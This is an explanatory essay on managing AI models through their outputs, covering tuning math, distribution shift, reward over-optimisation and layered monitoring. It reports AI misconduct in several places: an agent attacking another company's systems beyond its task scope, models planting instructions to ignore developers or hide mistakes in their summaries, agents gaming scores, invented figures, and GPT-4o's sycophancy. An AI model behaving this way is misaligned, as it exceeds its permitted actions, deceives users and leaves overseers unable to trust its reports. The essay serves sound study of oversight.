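# Managing AI systems by their outputs, and the problem of unusual inputs

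## What does it mean to manage an AI system by its outputs?

Managing an AI system by its outputs means observing its answers or actions, scoring them, and correcting the system until the scores are good, without needing to know how it works inside. The companies behind today's chatbots mainly work this way. Their checks cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try or happened to come across, but a system in use keeps receiving new ones.

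An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote and can reread. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is instead a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that the output depends on a further set of numbers, called parameters, and that a large model can have billions of them. An automatic training procedure adjusts the parameters little by little, over an enormous body of text, until the network predicts the text well. The developers can print out every parameter, but they will find no line that sets, for example, how polite the model is.

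Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. The makers set the conditions for growth, and the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. As a result, a network may have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing", as Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, put it in Fortune (2021). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described laboratories that still test a model by giving it a task and watching what it does. Each leading laboratory now also has a team working on white-box methods, which examine a model's parameters or its internal activity, but how far those methods can help is disputed.

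The term "black box" describes a way of studying a system only through its inputs and outputs. The name is slightly odd here, because the developer, at least, can inspect every number in the system.

### The management loop

Stripped to its steps, the method runs like this:

1. State the behaviour you want. OpenAI, for instance, has a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should respond.
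2. Collect outputs, by giving the model prompts and recording what it writes.
3. Score them. The scores can come from people, from fixed rules, or from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human or AI judgements how to rate outputs.
4. Adjust the model by tuning, which is further training on examples or scores, so that highly rated responses become likelier.
5. Test again with evaluations. An evaluation is a set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs.
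6. Release the model, often to a small group of users first.
7. Monitor it. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that checks outputs while the system runs.
8. Patch the model or roll it back if the outputs go wrong, then revise the scores and tests and go round again.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one pass through this loop in unusual detail. In April 2025 the company updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, a fault researchers call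 sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy before release. The evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the fault clear. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

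The loop arguably worked here, since OpenAI began withdrawing the bad version within four days. It could act that quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, often enough for many people to notice, and anyone who saw it could recognise it. The A/B test is more worrying because it measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like flattery. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the faulty version.

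### What counts as an output

An output is anything the model produces that others can observe, such as an answer, a risk score, a refusal, or a command sent to another computer. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is also an output, and where the developer shows it, people can read it and score it. But people usually read it to learn how the model arrived at its answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes that process accurately.

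A model's chain of thought can be informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read the reasoning of one agent, which, Axios reports, noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." From a log of the agent's actions alone, the investigators could only have guessed at this reasoning. But the same article describes tools from Google DeepMind for finding "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", which would be pointless if the two always matched. It is therefore safer to treat a chain of thought as one more output, often a very useful one, and to seek separate evidence before taking it as a description of the model's internal workings.

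### Ashby's sealed box

Engineers worked out how to reason about a system from its inputs and outputs long before there were language models. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a book on the study of control and communication in machines and living things, Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter to what he called the Problem of the Black Box. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Sometimes the problem was literal. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair.

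All the experimenter has is a protocol, a running record of inputs and outputs. Everything that he can know about the box comes from rearranging that record, "all that, and nothing more". Ashby's worked example is a box with two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. After seventeen observations the experimenter can tabulate which state came next:

| Input setting | from f | from g | from h | from j |
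|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

The seven filled cells are enough for the experimenter to control the box. To move it from f to h, for example, the experimenter sets the input to β. The experimenter doesn't need to know what is inside the box, and in this sense a regulator can work from inputs and outputs alone.

The eighth cell is empty because the box was in state g only once, at the start, with the input at α. The experimenter can't return the box to g to fill the cell, because no entry in the table leads there. Ashby calls such states inaccessible, and his most dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it. The seven full cells don't determine the eighth, either. Ashby cites a result of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce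 any given behaviour, so two boxes can match in all seven observed cells and still differ in the eighth.

A later chapter adds a limit on control itself. When someone puts a cold flask into a water bath with a thermostat, no information about the flask reaches the thermostat until the water has begun to cool, so its only signal is the error in temperature. A regulator of this type can therefore never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it receives to act on. In practice it still works well, provided that errors come in degrees, so that small ones arrive first and prompt a correction before the large ones.

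OpenAI's flattering model more or less met that condition, because most of the damage came in small amounts and the company could withdraw the model. Correcting a system after it makes an error is too late if its first visible error is also its worst.

### Distributions and shifts

For a language model, the counterpart of Ashby's empty cell is an input unlike those its developers used. In statistical terms, a distribution is the range of inputs that a system receives, together with how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the data behind the system. Developers use different data to train, tune and test a system, so anyone using the term should always specify which data they mean. Distribution shift is a difference between training or testing and actual use, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers.

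Standard learning methods assume that every example, in both training and use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that performance can fall quickly when this assumption doesn't hold, and that even minor changes in the data can matter.

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer. One can split their joint distribution in two ways:

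$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag fraudulent incoming messages.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays put. The bank opens in Portugal and messages begin to arrive in Portuguese. A given message is as fraudulent or as honest as it ever was, but the model now has to judge messages of a kind that it has seldom seen. How much this hurts depends on the distance. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, finds language models fairly resilient to mild covariate shift, thanks to their broad training, and liable to abrupt failure when the change is severe, as with a new language or highly specialised jargon. (Which languages count as a severe change varies, of course, from model to model.)

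In label shift, which Ullrich and colleagues call target shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, a wave of scams might raise the share of fraud from 1% to 10% of messages, while the scams themselves look the same as before. A model that catches 90% of frauds would then miss 100 frauds in every 10,000 messages instead of 10, even though the model hasn't changed and no message has become harder to judge.

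In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. For example, if scammers start copying the bank's security notice word for word, a text that used to be genuine is now usually a fraud. The model's old answer is then wrong, and more careful use of what it has learned won't help. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that the model may have to relearn the task, for instance by being tuned on new examples.

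All three are changes in a whole population of inputs, whereas an outlier is a single unusual input. For example, a customer writes to the bank in verse and the model misjudges the message, but the next day's messages are like the previous day's. In gradual drift, each message looks unremarkable, but the mix changes from month to month. A check for strange individual messages may catch the poem but miss the drift, while a check on monthly averages may do the opposite.

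### Familiar to which data?

Inputs to the bank's model can be compared with one set of data, the training data. For a language model there are at least three sets: the huge collection of text from its original training, the much smaller set of examples and scores from tuning, and the inputs in the evaluations. An input can resemble text from the original training but be unlike anything in the other two sets.

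The original training data are themselves a blend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the simple abstraction

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j P_j$$

in which each $P_j$ is the distribution of one source (news, say, or computer code) and $w_j$ is the weight of that source in the blend. With enough sources almost everything is in there somewhere, perhaps with a tiny weight. That makes it hard to say what lies outside. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, makes the point that web-scale training leaves the boundary between inside and outside ill-defined, and that being out of distribution is a relation between an input and a particular model.

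Researchers who want a clear case of out-of-distribution input have to construct one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a corpus of short stories that should contain no typos because GPT‑4 wrote them. It fed the stories to a language model character by character, then put single typos into a chosen percentage of the words. A model trained only on this corpus has seen essentially no typos before, so "out-of-distribution" has an exact meaning here. Neither typos nor most other inputs can be classified this precisely for a model trained on a large part of the web.

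The tuning data are small enough to search. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes such a search. For each test set, the researchers wrote down the property that was supposed to set it apart from the tuning data, such as extreme flattery of the user. They then had a language model check that almost all the test conversations had the property and almost none of the tuning conversations did. "Out-of-distribution" therefore refers to a specific property that is rare in the tuning data. One of their samples is a harmless exchange of knock-knock jokes in Swahili. A large model can tell the joke because it has probably read plenty of Swahili in its original training, but English-only evaluations would not show whether tuning in English has also shaped how it behaves in Swahili.

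*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) sorts tests by their relation to the training data: tests that match it, tests that cover only some of its domains, and out-of-distribution tests. The last group includes tests that look similar to the training data on the surface but differ substantially in source, format, language or style. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, so changing the judge changes the benchmark even if every prompt stays the same. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If such a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests.

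Meanwhile, the distribution of inputs in use keeps changing, which makes comparison difficult. Users adapt their prompts to the model's outputs, and the next round of tuning changes the model in turn.

### Ordinary features, new combinations

An input can be new even when each of its features is common. A request to an assistant can be described by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in English, whether it comes late in a long conversation, whether it has a spreadsheet attached, whether the writer is upset, and whether it concerns a medicine. Thirty common features like these give $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. For example, an upset nurse might ask in Swahili, forty messages into a conversation, about a dose in an attached spreadsheet. Neither the nurse nor the question is unusual, but it's quite possible that no example in the tuning data or the evaluations combined those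 features.

An assistant that answers one million requests a day would need 1,074 days, almost three years, to receive every combination once, even if no combination repeated. An evaluation with 10,000 prompts covers at most one combination in about 107,000.

These figures count situations, not failures. Many combinations never occur, most of the features make no difference to most answers, and models regularly cope with combinations they haven't met before. But there are too many combinations to check one by one, so developers have to rely on the model's good behaviour carrying over from the ones they tried to the ones nobody has. At a million requests a day, even a kind of request that makes up one in a million arrives once a day on average.

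## How can people adjust a model without knowing how it works?

People can adjust a language model by writing instructions into its prompt, by tuning it on example answers, or by tuning it on judgements of its own answers. Each method usually gives more control over the model than the one before, and none requires anyone to decide which of the model's billions of parameters should change.

### Instructions, examples and judgements

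An operator can change a model's behavior without changing its parameters by writing instructions in the system prompt. This text, such as "answer in two sentences and give no legal advice", goes before the user's message, and the network computes its reply from both. The effect is immediate and easy to undo, which made the system prompt a natural place for OpenAI's Sunday-night patch to GPT‑4o. ChatGPT users can do something similar with custom instructions.

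Finding a good prompt is largely trial and error. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a strong prompt for GPT‑3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so they could compare it with their own tuned models. Two of them each spent an hour experimenting with GPT‑3, and the team kept the prompt that received the highest score from a reward model.

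Tuning on examples changes the model's parameters. People write the answers they want, and training makes each word of those answers more likely, given the prompt and the words before it. The training procedure, called gradient descent, calculates whether a tiny increase in each parameter would make the example answer more or less likely, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that makes it more likely. It repeats this over many examples. The calculation runs through the whole network, so it requires access to the parameters, but no one has to know what any of them does.

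To tune a model on judgements, people compare answers that the model wrote. Recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and a comparison also shows which of the model's present behaviours to discourage. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs could then score new answers without a person.

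### From comparisons to a score

Developers commonly turn comparisons into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and for two replies A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities the same.

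The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. The penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if the chosen reply's reward is 1 higher than its rival's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Gradient descent reduces the average penalty.

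The developer can now tune the language model towards high rewards, but usually adds a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $D$ for the collection of tuning prompts. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the tuned model's own replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change.

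*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any prompt, the objective equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

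Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The starting model writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then A keeps its weight of $0.7\times e^0=0.7$, while B's weight becomes $0.3\times e^2\approx 2.22$. Dividing by the total, 2.92, gives B a probability of about 0.76. The objective is 0.30 if the developer leaves the model alone, 0.40 if the model always writes B, and 0.54 at the optimum. B's probability would rise only to 0.34 if $\beta$ were 5, but would exceed 0.999 if $\beta$ were 0.1.

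The objective averages only over the prompts in $D$, so if $D$ contains no Swahili, no part of the objective concerns Swahili. The derivation also assumes that the model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting the others. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so tuning in English will probably change the answers in Swahili, but the objective doesn't determine how. Tuned behaviour can carry over to other languages, though it doesn't always. More than 96% of the data that Ouyang and colleagues used was in English, and the tuned model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

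A developer can also skip the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how to rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the probabilities. The reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. The first term is $0.5\ln(0.76/0.3)\approx 0.46$ for B and $0.5\ln(0.24/0.7)\approx -0.54$ for A, which recovers the original difference of 1. The developer can therefore use this first term in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and tune the model directly on people's comparisons.

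### Evidence that tuning works

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried all three methods on GPT‑3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts to tune the model on example answers and about 33,000 to train the reward model. The last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

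Labellers liked plain GPT‑3 least. They preferred GPT‑3 with a careful prompt, liked GPT‑3 tuned on examples more, and liked InstructGPT, which was also tuned on people's preferences, most. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT‑3's about 85% of the time, and to those of GPT‑3 with a careful prompt about 71% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT‑3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT‑3 in 41%.

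The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the tuning data, and labellers who had produced none of that data gave similar judgments. This is decent evidence that the model had learned more than the preferences of one team. But the test prompts came from the same service as the tuning prompts, so the test covered new customers more than new kinds of request. InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it could still accept a question's false premise. The researchers measured whether its statements were true rather than whether it was honest, because measuring honesty would have meant comparing its answers with its beliefs, and they described the model as "a big black box".

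More recently, AI agents have taken over much of the work of finding a tuning method. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. In August 2026 came a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. (A revised version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.)

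The study covered ten faults: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, power seeking, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a proxy for the user's goal, and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, the researchers chose a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, tuned the model for about half an hour on one processor, received scores on three to five sets of tests, and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

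The main measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of this share across the tests, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one test.

The deception tests checked whether a model would contradict something it knew when the user applied pressure or inserted a false statement. The best method from one run used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the inserted statement was true. It trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, because training it to ignore such additions would also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. This method closed 82% of the gap. Across the ten faults, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic.

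Chen and colleagues checked the fixes on held-out tests that the agents had neither seen nor been told about. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untuned model on these tests. Some of the tests were more demanding than others. The test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys hidden instructions, switched to agents that use tools, while the test for power seeking used other games from the same collection. The researchers also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries over several turns to draw out the fault. The tuned models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

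The breadth of the tests mattered a great deal. When a team of agents worked against a single prompt-injection test, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

Tuning also lowered scores for following instructions on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The study's safeguard was supposed to reject methods that damaged general ability, but it used so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

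For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The result mostly shows how much one can gain by testing many methods and scoring each one.

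Some of these methods relied on more than the model's outputs. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods used activation steering, a white-box method that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. That run closed 26.4% of the gap. In a restricted run, the agents could use only example answers and a term that kept the model's output probabilities close to a frozen copy's, and they closed 18.7%. With example answers alone, they closed 4.5%. Each figure comes from a single run on a single model, but most of the gain on this fault seems to have been possible without steering.

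The method also depends on somebody being able to score the faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks, where an agent's work could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

### When the score comes apart from what it stands for

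The agents cheated in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score through random variation. Ordinary tuning can also raise a score without improving the model, even when no one intends to cheat.

The earlier formula shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a third possible reply, C, an odd string of text that the starting model writes once in a million times. No labeller has ever compared anything like it, and the reward model happens to give it a reward of 10. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its weight is $10^{-6}\times e^{20}\approx 485$, against 2.92 for A and B together, so a model at the ideal solution would write C more than 99% of the time. In practice, training can reinforce C only if the model happens to write it during training, so this collapse may not happen. But training always pushes the model towards whatever the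 reward model overrates, and the reward model's mistakes are likely to be worst on replies unlike those it learned from.

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people often enough would have cost too much. This model supplied the "gold" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then selected or tuned answers to score highly on the smaller models. At first both scores rose, but past a certain point the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

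In one set of experiments the program generated $n$ answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero, the level of the starting model, at twice that distance. The researchers settled on this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

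Random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus ordinary noise, harder selection would pick up more noise, and the gold score would rise more slowly than expected, but it would still rise. Something more systematic must be going wrong as the answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. In these experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

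More human judgements do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, so on this rough form of the law ten times the labelling buys about 11% more improvement. The theory behind it assumes that the rewards of different replies are independent, so that judging one reveals nothing about another. That is too gloomy for real text, but the curve fitted the experiments closely.

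The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in models tuned directly on comparisons. Smaller models were especially likely to rely on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The August 2026 study hints at the same pattern. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the Petri score (lower is safer) from 7.5 to 5.4. The winning method lowered it only to 5.7, although it had scored higher on the tests the agents were working against. The difference is within the margin of error, and the researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults, so this may just reflect a limit on how safe such a small model can become.

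### The GPT‑4o update

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no gold score. OpenAI tunes ChatGPT's models first on ideal answers and then on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this mixture, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

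Changing how much weight each signal gets can reverse a model's habits, even if the signals themselves stay the same. OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the main signal favours a frank reply over a flattering one by 1 point, the clicks favour the flattering reply by 1 point, and the starting model writes each half the time. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8, the clicks have a weight of 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model writes the frank reply 77% of the time. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, it does so 40% of the time.

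OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes, which also included improvements to memory and fresher data. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened widely.

Before release, the model did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch excessive praise of ordinary users. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just added those clicks to the reward, so the test was a poor way to find problems with them.

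The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI later described its decision to launch despite their doubts as "the wrong call".

Engineers started with the weakest fix, a new system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. They then rolled back the model, which removed the rest. Neither fix required them to find out where in the network the flattery came from.

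OpenAI's first list of remedies included giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, revising its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and offering a choice of default personalities. The second list gave more detail on how the company decides whether to launch a model. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. OpenAI would also test specifically for sycophancy, and might let volunteers try some models in an extra "alpha" phase.

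Nearly all of these remedies add new judgements of outputs or change which judgements count most. They should make this particular fault less likely to recur, but a fault that nobody has thought to score could still get through. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that it would rely partly on real-world use to reveal subtler problems.

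## How are outputs monitored once a system is in use?

Operators usually monitor a system in stages, each of which covers fewer outputs and costs more per output. Software records nearly everything, cheap automatic checks run over most of the record, slower reviewers read what those checks flag, and people look at the few cases that remain.

### From log to intervention

An AI assistant that answers a million requests a day might get one from an upset nurse asking in Swahili about a dose in a spreadsheet. It could answer with a dose ten times too high.

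The operator's software first logs the exchange. A good log includes the nurse's message, the attached file, the answer, any commands the model issued, its chain of thought if it wrote one, and the versions of the model and the system prompt. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell later whether a fault began with an update. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no data, so a reviewer may have to judge an answer without seeing the rest of the conversation.

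Closely reading a million conversations would be too expensive, so the operator samples them. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common a fault is. A targeted sample, such as every conversation that mentions a medicine, finds more faults but can't be used to estimate their rate across the whole service. The nurse's conversation will probably be in the targeted sample if the filter for medicines works in Swahili.

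Automatic metrics are counts and averages computed over all the traffic, such as the share of refusals, the length of answers or the mix of languages. If an update makes the model refuse twice as often, a graph of the refusal rate shows the change within minutes. But a single wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, changes these metrics too little to notice.

To judge single answers, the operator needs a classifier or a model reviewer. A classifier is usually a small model that scores one fault. A model reviewer is a language model that reads the conversation with written instructions on what to look for. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and use. A model reviewer can compare the dose with the spreadsheet, which a classifier for abusive language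 cannot do. But if the operator built the reviewer from the same model as the assistant, it may misread the spreadsheet in the same way.

People then look at the cases that the reviewer flags. They decide each case, and their decisions also show how often the automatic checks are wrong, which the operator can't learn from the checks themselves.

Somebody also has to decide in advance what triggers an alert, who receives it and at what hour, and what that person may do about it. The options range from warning the user to pausing the conversation, switching off a feature or rolling back the model. What an alert can achieve depends on when the check runs. The operator can hold back every answer until the check has finished, which makes all users wait, or release the answer and check it afterwards. If a nurse asks about a dose and the check runs afterwards, the nurse has already read the answer,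 so an alert can only help get a correction to the ward and protect the next person who asks.

### Signals that come late

A crash, a malformed answer or a forbidden command shows up at once. Users' clicks and complaints arrive within minutes or days. It can take much longer to find out whether an answer was right. A bank may learn that its model missed a fraud only when the customer reads a statement, and a hospital may learn whether a diagnosis was right only after a week of tests. Sometimes nobody ever finds out. If an alarm leads doctors to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether the alarm was right or the patient was never going to fall ill.

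In the meantime, operators monitor indirect signs of whether outputs were good. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read conversations for signs that the model failed to help, including signs users give unconsciously. The company claims that this can expose misbehaviour even when users haven't noticed a problem. That would improve on counting thumbs-up clicks, which rewarded flattery in April 2025. But if a nurse trusts a wrong dose and thanks the model, the conversation gives the reviewing model very little evidence of the error.

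Evidence can also sit in the logs unnoticed. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of odd or worrying behaviour. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so that it can continue when its memory fills up. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian account of the reports, describes an unreleased model that inserted unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. Another incident, in which a model ended up inventing revenue figures, was discovered after ten days.

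According to the same reports, continuous monitoring found instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the monitored summaries written during the training of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, against 0.27% for the later GPT‑6 Astra. Comparing these rates assumes that the monitors were equally good at spotting the behaviour in both models. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that it tracks such flags throughout a training run and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change the run.

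### Ten thousand alerts for 95 faults

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's million daily outputs are bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Each day it raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts point to a real fault.

In general, if $p$ is the share of bad outputs, $s$ the share of them that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

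$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate $f$ matters far more than the catch rate $s$. Raising $s$ from 95% to 100% would add five true alerts to the existing ten thousand, while cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would remove about nine thousand false ones.

At five minutes per alert, 10,094 alerts would take about 840 hours, or a full day's work for 105 people. More than 99% of the conversations they read would be harmless, which would make it hard to stay attentive.

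The usual remedy is a second reviewer that reads only what the first monitor flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 0.5% of the false ones. On average that leaves 85.5 true alerts and 50 false ones, so about 63% of the remaining alerts are real, and one or two people can read them all in a day. However, more faults get through, because the second reviewer drops nine or ten in addition to the five that the first monitor missed.

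The 63% holds only if the two reviewers' errors are independent, so that an output the first misjudges is no more likely than any other to be misjudged by the second. That is a strong assumption for two language models. Suppose both tend to wrongly flag medical questions containing words like "overdose" and "lethal", and the second therefore confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms. About 2,000 false alerts would remain, and the share of real ones would drop to 4%. An operator can check for this by having people label a sample of the alerts and measuring how often both reviewers are wrong about the same output.

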